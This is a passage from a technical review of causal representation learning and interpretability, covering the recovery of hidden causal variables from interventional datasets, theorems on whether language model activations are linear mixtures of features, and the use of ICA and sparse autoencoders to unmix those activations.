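Any weighted sum of two constant combinations is also constant. Apart from scale, x₁ is the only combination that is constant in both of the first two datasets, so it must be a hidden variable. Comparing the other pairs of datasets gives x₂ and x₃ − x₁. The paper's method achieves the same effect by searching for the unmixing that leaves the fewest varying variables across all the datasets.

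The causal mechanisms can take any form. The main condition is that for any two variables, some dataset fixes the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. If experimenters can choose which variables each dataset fixes, 2⌈log₂ d⌉ datasets are enough for d variables. For 100 variables, that is 14 datasets, whereas interventions on single variables would require 100. However, few real interventions hold a variable exactly constant.

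Researchers sometimes want only to predict the combined effect of several interventions, such as drugs. Varici and colleagues show that this does not require recovering the hidden variables. Interventions on different variables change different squares, so their effects on the precision matrix add up. The precision matrix for the interventions of datasets 1 and 2 combined is therefore the sum of the two datasets' matrices minus the reference matrix. Its first row is (5, 1, −1), which matches the structural equations. Scores can be combined in the same way when the mechanisms or the mixing are nonlinear.

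### General environments

All the causal mechanisms may differ at once between hospitals or cell types. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) proves that one can still recover the whole graph from data from such environments if the mechanisms are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. The paper's algorithm is LiNGCReL (Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Representation Learning).

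Suppose that the link from y₁ to y₂ has weight a and the link from y₂ to y₃ has weight b, and that both weights vary between environments. ICA on the leaking sensors in each environment recovers the noise terms

n₁ = x₁
n₂ = x₂ − ax₁
n₃ = x₃ − x₁ − bx₂

up to order and scale. LiNGCReL matches the noise terms across environments by the shapes of their distributions, which must all be different. It then examines how the weights of each noise term vary. Those for n₁ always lie along one direction, so y₁ has no causes. Those for n₂ span two directions, x₁ and x₂, so y₂ has one cause. Those for n₃ also span two, x₂ and x₃ − x₁, so y₃ has one cause too.

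Because y₃ depends on y₂, the algorithm finds y₂ by looking for a direction shared by the sets for n₂ and n₃, and the only one is x₂. For y₃ it can choose any combination of x₂ and x₃ − x₁ that includes some x₃ − x₁. The recovered y₃ may therefore still contain y₂, its surrounding parent, but it no longer contains the leak from y₁. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the ambiguity about surrounding parents is unavoidable without hard interventions.

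LiNGCReL can distinguish the leak from a causal link because the weight b varies between environments and the strength of the leak does not. This reliance on varying weights is also its main weakness. If there were no leak and y₁ directly caused y₃ with a weight of 1 in every environment, the recordings would be the same and LiNGCReL would remove a real link. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude this case by assuming that the weights vary freely, which holds with probability 1 if they come from continuous distributions. This assumption would be a poor one for a biological mechanism that works the same way in everyone.

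When the weights do vary freely and everything changes at once, d environments are enough for d hidden variables. With soft interventions on single variables, the number needed for some graphs grows with d². In simulations with 5, 8 or 10 hidden variables, LiNGCReL recovered the exact graph for about 80% of the models.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear mixing and nonlinear mechanisms with additive Gaussian noise. This extension requires many more environments, because derivatives of the log density up to third order must all vary independently. Under the paper's conditions, a chain of three variables would require 13 environments.

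The theorems described so far also assume that no outside factor influences more than one hidden variable. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, by Li, Pan and Bareinboim, allows such factors but assumes that the causal graph is known. It gives an algorithm that determines which hidden variables can be separated from each other using a given collection of datasets. In the paper's hypothetical EEG example, how well epilepsy patients sleep differs between hospitals in different countries, and patients' social circumstances affect both their sleep and their drug treatment. Clinicians would want to separate sleep from the drug treatment, but might not need to separate the treatment from the seizures it controls.

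The main results for linear mixing, with d hidden variables, are:

| Source | What changes between datasets | Causal mechanisms | Recovery | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One variable, hard intervention | Linear | Order and scale; full graph | d + 1 |
| Squires and colleagues | One variable, soft intervention that changes more than the noise | Linear | Up to ancestors | d + 1 |
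| Zhang and colleagues | One variable, soft intervention | Nonlinear, with linear interventional faithfulness | Up to ancestors | At least d + 1 |
| Varici and colleagues | One variable, hard intervention | Almost any | Order and scale; full graph | d + 1 |
| Varici and colleagues | One variable, soft intervention | Sufficiently nonlinear | Full graph; variables may contain surrounding parents | d + 1 |
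| *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* | Several variables held constant | Any | Order and scale | 2⌈log₂ d⌉ if well chosen |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any or all mechanisms | Linear, non-Gaussian noise, freely varying weights | Full graph; variables may contain surrounding parents | d |

### Finite samples and noisy sensors

In real data, no estimated difference between precision matrices has a rank of exactly one or two, so Squires and colleagues treat a matrix as having rank one if its largest singular value accounts for at least 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. A stricter threshold keeps more ancestors and gives a denser graph.

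Sensor noise causes a different problem, because the theorems above assume that x = Ay, or its nonlinear equivalent, holds exactly. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to each leaking sensor, the difference between dataset 1 and the reference still has rank one, because the sensor noise is the same in both. But its direction changes from (1, 0, 0) to (5, 1, 3), up to scale. The variable recovered as y₁ now contains a good deal of the other variables, and we can't detect this from the rank.

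Wu and colleagues include sensor noise in their model and estimate the hidden variables by empirical Bayes, which learns the variables' distribution from all the samples and uses it to correct each one. If a measurement y is a true value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best estimate of the true value is

y + σ² × (the score at y)

where the score comes from the distribution of the measurements. For example, if the true value is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and the same variance as the noise, the score is −y/(2σ²) and the estimate is y/2. Their algorithm alternates between correcting the hidden variables in this way and updating the mixing matrix and the noise variance. It estimates the score more efficiently by using the causal graph, since mechanisms that no intervention has changed are the same in every dataset.

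The method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on simulated data and on partly simulated single-cell data. But it must be given the causal graph and the target of each intervention, which the other methods in this section are designed to infer. It also assumes that the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular, which rules out the leaking sensors.

### Signs of a wrong number of variables or a changing mixture

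Suppose an analyst has only the second and third leaking sensors and assumes there are two hidden variables. Datasets 1, 2 and 3 each contain one hard intervention, so in a two-variable model at least two of the interventions must have the same target. The difference between those two datasets' precision matrices should then have rank one. But the difference has rank two for every pair, so two variables are not enough.

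Assuming too many variables is harder to notice. The finite-sample version of Squires and colleagues' algorithm assumes that there are as many hidden variables as interventions and that each intervention targets a different variable. If two interventions target the same variable, the algorithm returns an extra variable that doesn't exist. A warning sign is that almost nothing remains of the second intervention's difference after step 2 removes the real variable's direction. The 99% threshold doesn't detect this because it depends on the relative sizes of the singular values, so the analyst would have to check their absolute sizes too.

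A difference with a rank above two suggests that more than one mechanism has changed. Squires and colleagues tested this check on 500 simulated models with one target per intervention and 500 with two. With 2,500 samples, it told the two groups apart much better than chance. But it can miss some violations. If no hidden variable causes another, intervening on two of them produces a change in the precision matrix of rank two, which is within the limit.

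Every method in this section also requires the mixing to stay the same. If an EEG cap moves between sessions, many mixing weights change together, and the rank of the difference will probably exceed two. A smaller change can pass unnoticed. If the leak of y₁ into the third sensor falls to half its strength, the last square becomes (x₃ − ½x₁ − x₂)², and the difference has rank two. The same difference would arise if an intervention had weakened a direct causal link from y₁ to y₃.

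Having more sensors than hidden variables helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a fourth sensor records y₂ + y₃. With the original leak, x₄ = x₂ + x₃ − x₁, and this holds however the causal mechanisms change. If the leak halves, the equation fails, which shows that the mixing has changed. With sensor noise, the equation would hold only approximately. It would also miss some changes in the mixing. For instance, if y₁ reached every sensor twice as strongly, the equation would still hold and the change would look like a causal one.

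## Whether a network's activations are a linear mixture

Unmixing methods require measurements that are weighted sums of hidden variables, as electrode readings are. A neural network computes its activations through many nonlinear steps, so using these methods on it requires a separate justification. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden variables generate the data through a nonlinear process, and that a network trained to classify the data learns to undo this process up to a linear map. The activations x would then be Ay, where y is the vector of hidden variables and A is an unknown matrix, and blind source separation could be used to try to recover y.

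For example, a vision model's activation for a picture of an elephant, added to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, is close to its activation for a picture of both. In ten such examples, the summed activations matched significantly better than a baseline, but summed pixels did not. However, separate objects in one picture are an easy case, and the result gives little evidence about properties such as tense or tone.

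### Two models with the same predictions

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) contains the first proof of this kind to cover modern language models. The proof applies to models that end in a softmax readout. Such a model turns the input into an activation x, has a vector uₖ for each possible output k, and predicts k with probability proportional to exp(uₖ·x). In GPT-2, x is the final-layer activation and the outputs are the possible next tokens.

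Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix, and every output vector by its inverse transpose, leaves all the predictions unchanged. The theorem shows that this is the only freedom. If two models with activations x and x′ always make the same predictions, a linear map turns x into x′:

1. Divide the probability of output k by that of output l and take the logarithm. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves (uₖ − uₗ)·x.
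2. The other model gives the same ratio, so (uₖ − uₗ)·x = (u′ₖ − u′ₗ)·x′.
3. If the activations have m entries, m pairs of outputs give m such equations. Together they say that Lx = L′x′.
4. If L and L′ are invertible, then x′ = L′⁻¹Lx.

The last step needs at least m + 1 outputs with sufficiently varied vectors, which a language model's large vocabulary normally supplies.

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Linear maps aligned the final layers much better than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

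Even after the best linear map, the activations of two separately trained networks can match only loosely. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, compared two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M. They measured the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space. Reordering the entries of one model's activations to match the other's left an error of 0.219, and the best linear map reduced this only to 0.131. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of their input, the best linear map reduced the error from 0.197 to 0.036.

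Even perfect agreement between two networks would not be enough for unmixing, because both could distort the true hidden variables in the same way. As Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true hidden variables.

### From agreement to the true variables

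Relating activations to the hidden variables requires a model of how the data are generated. Reizinger and colleagues assume that each class has a centre on a sphere and that the hidden variables of its members scatter around it. Under these assumptions, an optimal classifier recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map.

Zhou and Klindt use a more general model:

- An invertible nonlinear function turns the hidden variables y into the input, for example an image.
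- The true probability of label k is proportional to exp(wₖ·y).
- The network turns the input into an activation x with m entries, and predicts label k with a probability proportional to exp(uₖ·x).

The labels may cause the hidden variables, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it, or be caused by them, as when someone names what a photograph shows.

Let r be the number of independent weighted sums of hidden variables that the label probabilities depend on. If m is at least r, the part of x that the readout uses is a linear function of y:

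1. With m ≥ r, a network can reproduce the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network does.
2. The log ratios must then agree, which gives (uₖ − uₗ)·x = (wₖ − wₗ)·y for every pair of labels.
3. The right-hand side is linear in y, so every weighted sum of x on the left must be too, however many nonlinear layers produced x.
4. The rest of x has no effect on the predictions, so it can be nonlinear.

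Much of the linearity in this conclusion comes from the second assumption, that the log odds of the labels are linear in y. If the log odds were linear in y₁³ instead of y₁, the same proof would show that the network represents y₁³ linearly. The assumption also cannot be used to distinguish causal variables from mixtures of them. In the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃, the noise terms are weighted sums of the causal variables, so the log odds are also linear in the noise terms, with different weights.

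The choice of variables matters, as a network trained on records of the board game Othello shows. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes that read each stone's colour from the network's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's. If we code each property as 1 or −1, a stone's colour is the product of its owner (current player or opponent) and the current player's colour, which is not a linear function of those two variables.

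In simulations, ordinary training came close to the optimum that the theorem describes. Zhou and Klindt passed five hidden variables through a fixed nonlinear network and trained encoders to assign its outputs to 100 classes. The encoders' activations were almost perfectly linear in the hidden variables.

### When the activation has too few dimensions

If m is smaller than r, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning that exceptions require special coincidences such as two labels with identical weights. The proof assumes that the best encoder is linear, with x = Ay, and derives a contradiction:

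1. Because m is too small, y can move along a line on which Ay = 0 but the true label probabilities change. The network predicts all labels with equal probability everywhere on this line.
2. A nonlinear encoder could change the activation in one small region of y and leave it alone elsewhere. If x = Ay is optimal, no such change can improve the predictions.
3. On the line, this requires the sum over labels of (uₖ − ū)exp(wₖ·y) to be 0, where ū is the average of the output vectors. Exponentials that grow at different rates cannot cancel along a whole stretch of the line, so every uₖ must equal ū.
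4. But if all the output vectors are the same, the network gives every label the same probability for every input. Some linear encoders do better than that, so the original one was not optimal.

Zhou and Klindt tested both theorems with 64 labels that depended on eight hidden variables. They trained linear encoders and small neural networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 output dimensions, using three distributions for the hidden variables and ten runs of each configuration. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the neural networks came closer to the true probabilities than the linear encoders did for all three distributions. With 8 or 10, both types of encoder matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

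The change at eight dimensions agrees with the theorems. But the experiment measured only the quality of the predictions, so we don't know how strongly the smaller networks curved the hidden variables. A slight curve might do little harm to unmixing. The encoders also received the hidden variables directly instead of a nonlinear function of them.

The second theorem does not rule out linear superposition, because the number of activation entries needed depends on r, not on the number of hidden variables. If the labels depend on 1,000 features through only 100 weighted sums, an activation with 100 entries is enough for a linear encoder. A sparse dictionary might then recover all 1,000 features. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables fill a region of space. Exactly sparse variables violate this assumption, because vectors with only a few nonzero entries lie on lower-dimensional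 slices of the space.

Nobody knows r for a real language model. The vocabulary usually has many times more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the true log odds of the next token could depend on more weighted sums than the final layer can represent.

### Single neurons and tests on real activations

A third theorem by Zhou and Klindt gives conditions under which each neuron represents one hidden variable, so no unmixing is necessary. It requires as many neurons as hidden variables, so it does not cover superposition. Activations and hidden variables must also be non-negative, and training must favour small activations while keeping their total variance within classes fixed. Under these conditions, a neuron that adds two positive variables has a larger average squared activation than two separate neurons with the same total variance, so at the optimum each variable has its own neuron.

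The simulations reached this solution more reliably with weight decay, which penalises large network weights. Within a million updates, the alignment between neurons and hidden variables reached at least 0.90 in 3 of 10 runs without weight decay and in all 10 with the strongest setting. Allowing neurons to take negative values did little harm, but when the hidden variables were equally likely to be positive or negative, the alignment fell to 0.05.

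The true hidden variables of real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If neurons in two networks each capture one hidden variable, the neurons that are easiest to interpret should have close counterparts in the other network. They scored each neuron's interpretability automatically and calculated the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other network.

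The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The relation was weaker among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. For neurons recorded from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for a linear mixture, because neurons that respond to simple, common properties would probably be easy to interpret and easy to match even if the activations combined their hidden variables nonlinearly.

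### The final layer and the layers before it

The theorems assume optimal training on unlimited data. Zhou and Klindt also assume that the input determines the hidden variables completely, which a short text rarely does. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax this last assumption for next-token prediction. In their model, discrete concepts such as topic or tense generate both the context and the next token. The activation at the final layer is then approximately

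x ≈ A[log p(c | context)] + b

where the vector in brackets has one entry for every joint setting c of the concepts. What the model mixes linearly is therefore a set of log probabilities, for example that a passage is both formal and about sport. Ten yes-or-no concepts already have 1,024 joint settings. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar mixture from the log probabilities of individual concepts.

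The approximation requires the context and the next token together to nearly determine the concepts. It also requires certain tokens, considered without their context, to imply almost the same concept probabilities. But the entries of A come from the differences between those probabilities, so this second condition may shrink the linear term along with the error.

All these results depend on the softmax readout, so they apply only to the final layer. Lee and colleagues warn that other well-known proofs of linear representation have the same limit, although researchers use them to justify claims about earlier layers. For sentiment, probes and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final layer. The evidence for linear features in the middle layers is therefore mainly experimental.

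Nelson and colleagues offer a partial extension. If two networks produce the same outputs, and the layers after a given point change distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then the networks' activations at that point agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is already 0.46 for L = 0.1, and Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to test.

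Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide some evidence in *Spokes, not a Ring* that language models violate this assumption. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the layer 2 activation for a weekday towards the next weekday in equal steps. The layer 28 activation changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. If the later layers preserved distances, it would have changed at a steady rate. The test is not conclusive, because activations between weekdays seem to be rare in real text.

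### Circles and other features that are not single directions

Every activation can be written as x = Ay, since we could choose the identity matrix for A and x itself for y. The claim that activations are a linear mixture is therefore testable only if we restrict y. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for example, requires the entries of y to be non-negative and only a limited number to be nonzero for any input. The claim changes with the restrictions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

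The days of the week are the best-known problem for the view that each feature has one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months, in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve adding days or months. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for numbers and concentric layers for token position. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness each need several dimensions.

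A circle can still fit x = Ay in two ways. One uses two hidden variables, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the day's angle on the circle. The mixture is then linear, but cos θ and sin θ are not causal variables, because neither can change freely on its own. For example, setting cos θ to 0.5 leaves only two possible values for sin θ.

The other way uses seven hidden variables, one for each day, with only one active at a time. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes a similar reply, noting that Monday is linearly separable from the other days even if the days form a circle. But separability is a weak requirement, since a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others. The seven directions would also overlap a good deal. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle are 51 degrees apart, so a probe along Monday's direction would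 respond to Tuesday 62% as strongly as to Monday.

Gupta and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as seven separate states, which contradicts the claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the circles represent time continuously. If the circle did represent time continuously, Monday evening should lie closer to Tuesday. Clock times did shift the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a different direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of natural text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

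Defenders of linear methods can also argue that approximate linearity is enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two networks' activations agree up to a linear map and a small error, ICA's components agree up to order and sign, with an error of about the same order of magnitude, provided the components meet ICA's own conditions. This helps with features that curve slightly, but not with features that form a full circle, which is far from any straight line. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* offers another defence, the hypothesis that basic features are linear and later layers compute more complicated properties from them.

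### Causes of the text and variables of the computation

The variables that cause a text may differ from the ones a network uses to predict it. Suppose a storm keeps the characters in a story indoors, but the text says only that they stayed in. The storm causes their behaviour, but the network processes the words about their behaviour first and may infer the storm from them. A causal graph of the story would therefore not describe the order of the network's computation.

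Klindt and colleagues note that the assumption that hidden variables generate the data is controversial, and that it is more widely accepted that features can be extracted from the data. They say their theory works either way. That may be true for linear mixing, but the difference matters for causal claims, because an extracted feature need not cause anything.

In the Othello network, the variables that generate the data may differ from those the network represents linearly. The rules assign stones to black and white, and a natural account of how a game unfolds would use these colours. But the network's activations have clear linear directions for the current player's stones and the opponent's.

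Zhou and Klindt's theorem connects the two kinds of variable at the final layer, because the part of the activation that it proves linear is the part that affects the predictions. Earlier layers can contain information that the network does not use. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that regularities in the data can produce circles, and that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

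In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compared what information a model encodes with how much that information matters for prediction. They followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. For each property, they used a probe to find the directions that encode it, then measured how strongly the next-token loss responded to small changes along those directions. They compared this response with chance and with the result for a control probe with random labels.

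The two measures often diverged. In Pythia-1B, probes usually became more accurate as training went on, but for parts of speech, the sensitivity of the loss peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above the control level. Sensitivity is a closer measure of whether the network uses a concept than probe accuracy is, but it captures only the effect of very small changes, averaged over many tokens.

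ICA and ordinary sparse autoencoders cannot make this distinction, because they use only the activations at one layer. Two networks with identical activations at that layer would give identical components, even if one network's later layers used a component and the other's did not. Researchers have to change the component and observe the output to tell these networks apart.

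## Unmixing activations with independent components and sparse dictionaries

If activations are roughly a linear mixture of features, the two main ways to unmix them are independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). ICA takes little compute and has a uniqueness theorem, but it cannot find more components than the activation has dimensions. An SAE can find many more, but two training runs on the same data often find different ones. Both methods have trouble with features that cause one another.

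### Independent components of word embeddings

Researchers have applied ICA to word embeddings, which are simpler than a language model's activations because each word has one fixed vector. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional embeddings on a corpus of mostly news text and separated them into 512 components. To test whether a component meant anything, they took the four words with the most extreme values at one end of the component and added an intruder word from the extremes of another. If the four words have something in common, a reader should be able to spot the intruder.

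Human annotators found the intruder for 42% of the ICA component ends on average, compared with 31% for the original embedding dimensions and 20% for guessing. The ICA score understates how interpretable the components are, because most had a meaning at only one end, so about half of the questions had no sensible answer. With GPT-3.5 in place of the human annotators, PCA scored slightly below the original dimensions.

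Components could also be combined by multiplying their values. In embeddings of fiction, one component had high values for words about sound and another for words about animals. The words with the highest products included "growl", "purr" and "bleating".

The same researchers later ran ICA on activations from Llama 3 in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (Musil and Mareček, 2024). They gave the model a short prompt about the meaning of each of 250,000 words and recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token. Before applying ICA, they used PCA to reduce each activation from 4,096 or 8,192 entries to 512 or 1,024. GPT-4o then named the components, which included more than 20 for particular languages and more than 40 related to computer code. The researchers acknowledge that some names may be poor. The PCA step may also lose rare features, because it discards directions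 with little variance.

Yamagiwa and colleagues, whom Musil and Mareček cite, found components that were consistent across languages and between words and images, which is better evidence that the components reflect meaning.

### Fitting ICA to a language model

Standard FastICA often fails on a language model's activations. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the whitening step, and a few components may keep changing long after the others have settled. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, address both problems. They collected one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and changed the procedure in three ways:

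1. They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening, which they call row normalisation.
2. Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every direction has almost stopped changing between updates. Liu and Han also accept a layer if 95% of the directions have stopped, and they mark the rest as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

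With raw activations and the standard rule, FastICA succeeded on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Row normalisation alone raised this to 8, the relaxed rule alone to 6, and both together to 10. Two of those ten layers therefore count only because the rule was relaxed.

Convergence is also weak evidence of accuracy. It means the search has stopped moving, and from another random start it might stop somewhere else. With row normalisation and the standard rule, Liu and Han's FastICA runs converged on 9 layers with 1,000 activations and on 8 with a million. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and 1,000 samples are far too few to estimate 768 directions reliably.

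Row normalisation divides each activation by its length, which divides all its feature strengths by the same number. This helps if some tokens have every feature scaled up. But if the strengths were independent to begin with, normalisation makes them dependent, because one very strong feature shrinks all the others. ICA's uniqueness theorem, which assumes independence, then holds only approximately.

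### What the components respond to

Liu and Han's components were much less Gaussian than random directions, and less so than the directions in public SAEs. To find out what each component responded to, Liu and Han fed the model longer and longer stretches of text ending at the same token until the component was again among the 15 strongest. In early layers, most components needed only the token itself or a few words. In deeper layers, more components needed a longer passage.

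The less Gaussian a component was, the less text it tended to need, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Nearly Gaussian sources are harder for ICA to separate, so it may isolate detectors of particular words more cleanly than detectors of broad properties such as topic.

Liu and Han then drew 50 converged components at random from each model for expert annotators to label. The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, tracked particular words. They labeled one component from GPT-2 Small "gaming language". It scored 16.4 on a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage during a fight, and −0.3 on a parallel sentence about a team overwhelmed by its workload.

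A second expert wrote new test prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of them supported and 6 partly supported. However, this expert knew which label was under test, and nobody labelled SAE features or random directions by the same procedure. The audit is good evidence that people can make sense of most ICA components, but it doesn't show whether these components are easier to understand than SAE features or random directions.

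A component's label can mislead, because the component reflects what the model has computed so far, which can differ from what the sentence means. In one of Liu and Han's examples, a paragraph uses "bank" in both senses, and components for finance were active even at the last use, "a bank of earth". The model processes text from left to right, so at the word "bank" it had not yet reached "of earth".

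### ICA compared with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. The sparse probing test trains a classifier on only the few features that best distinguish, say, world news from other news. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat smaller SAEs on the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han could compare them, so its advantage does not come just from having fewer components.

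Targeted probe perturbation tests control by setting the features most associated with one class to zero, then checking whether a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes do not. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it at larger numbers. This is probably because an SAE spreads a broad concept such as world news over many narrow features, so removing a few of them has little effect. Liu and Han caution that the results can depend heavily on the test's settings.

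The main limit of ICA is that it can find at most 768 components in a layer of GPT-2 Small, and under superposition the layer represents more features than that. Suppose that a two-dimensional activation stores three features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. An ICA component is a weighted sum of the two entries. A component with weights (1, 0) responds to the features along (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and one with weights (1, −1) responds to the features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). No choice of weights gives a component that responds to only one feature, so every component is still a mixture.

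Even without superposition, if features cause one another, a component labelled "water" might be only the water feature's noise term, as in the earlier ICA examples.

### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE avoids the limit on the number of components by assuming that few features are active at once. It turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, called the code, and then rebuilds the activation:

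z = σ(W(x − b))
x̂ = Dz + b

Here D is the dictionary, with one column for the direction of each learned feature. W contains the encoder's weights, b is an offset, and σ is a function that sets most entries to 0. In one common version, σ replaces negative values with 0, and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it tends to reduce the number of features the SAE uses at once. The columns of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. Instead, their σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to 0.

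### When sparsity determines the answer

Suppose for now that we know the dictionary and want only the code. The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some of them can be scaled and added to give another. If the spark is greater than 2k, at most one code with k or fewer active features can produce a given activation:

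1. Suppose that two different codes, z and z′, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0.
2. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so z − z′ has at most 2k.
3. Some set of 2k or fewer columns is therefore linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k.

In the two-dimensional example, no two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 are parallel, so any two are linearly independent. All three are linearly dependent, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) is √2 times the diagonal direction. The spark is therefore 3, which is greater than 2k only if k = 1.

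If only one feature is active, the activation identifies it. For example, (3, 0) can only be the feature along (1, 0) with strength 3. But if two features can be active, the activation (1, 1) has two explanations. The features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) might both have strength 1, or the feature along the diagonal (1, 1) might have strength √2. The L1 penalty is 2 for the pair and √2 for the diagonal feature, so it favours the diagonal feature whether or not that feature was present.

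The problem is usually less severe in more than two dimensions. Random directions in d dimensions almost certainly have a spark of d + 1, which for GPT-2 Small would allow up to 384 active features. But a network's features need not have random directions. For example, one direction could be the sum of two others.

Near-dependence is also a problem, because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* therefore uses a stronger condition. It requires a fixed γ > 0 such that, for every list of strengths v with at most 2k nonzero entries, the length of Dv is at least γ times the length of v. Two sparse codes that produce nearly the same activation must then be nearly equal.

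In practice, the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. The same paper proves a uniqueness theorem for this, assuming that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features with non-negative strengths, and that every set of K features can occur together with freely varying strengths. Any dictionary of the same size that meets the condition above and never needs more than K active features must then be the original one. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features for some activations.

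### Features that tend to occur together

Features that cause one another often occur together, which can lead an SAE to merge them. Suppose that a cause has the direction (1, 0) and is active on 10% of tokens. Its effect has the direction (0, 1), appears on half of those tokens, and never appears without the cause. Both have strength 1 whenever they are active. An SAE with two columns could learn the true directions, or it could replace the effect's direction with the diagonal. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the L1 penalty decides between them:

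| | Share of tokens | Penalty with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Penalty with (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause alone | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Cause and effect | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all tokens | | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Because the penalty favours the diagonal, the SAE has one feature for the cause without the effect and another, the diagonal, for the cause with the effect. These features are never active together, so an analyst would find a negative correlation between them, even though the true features are positively correlated. Increasing the diagonal feature would add both the cause and the effect, so the analyst could not tell which had changed the output.

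Researchers call a similar problem in language models feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion".

An effect with a large noise term of its own is less likely to be merged with its cause. The noise can make the effect stronger than the cause, and the dictionary with the diagonal cannot rebuild those activations using non-negative strengths. If the effect instead always had exactly half the cause's strength, the two would form a single direction, and no analysis of the activations alone could separate them.

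### Agreement between training runs

An SAE can also learn different features when trained twice on the same data. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched the features of each pair of SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

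SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training nine SAEs on Pythia helped only a little, because about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and improved with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. But high agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because in the example of the cause and its effect, every successful run with an L1 penalty would learn the same wrong direction.

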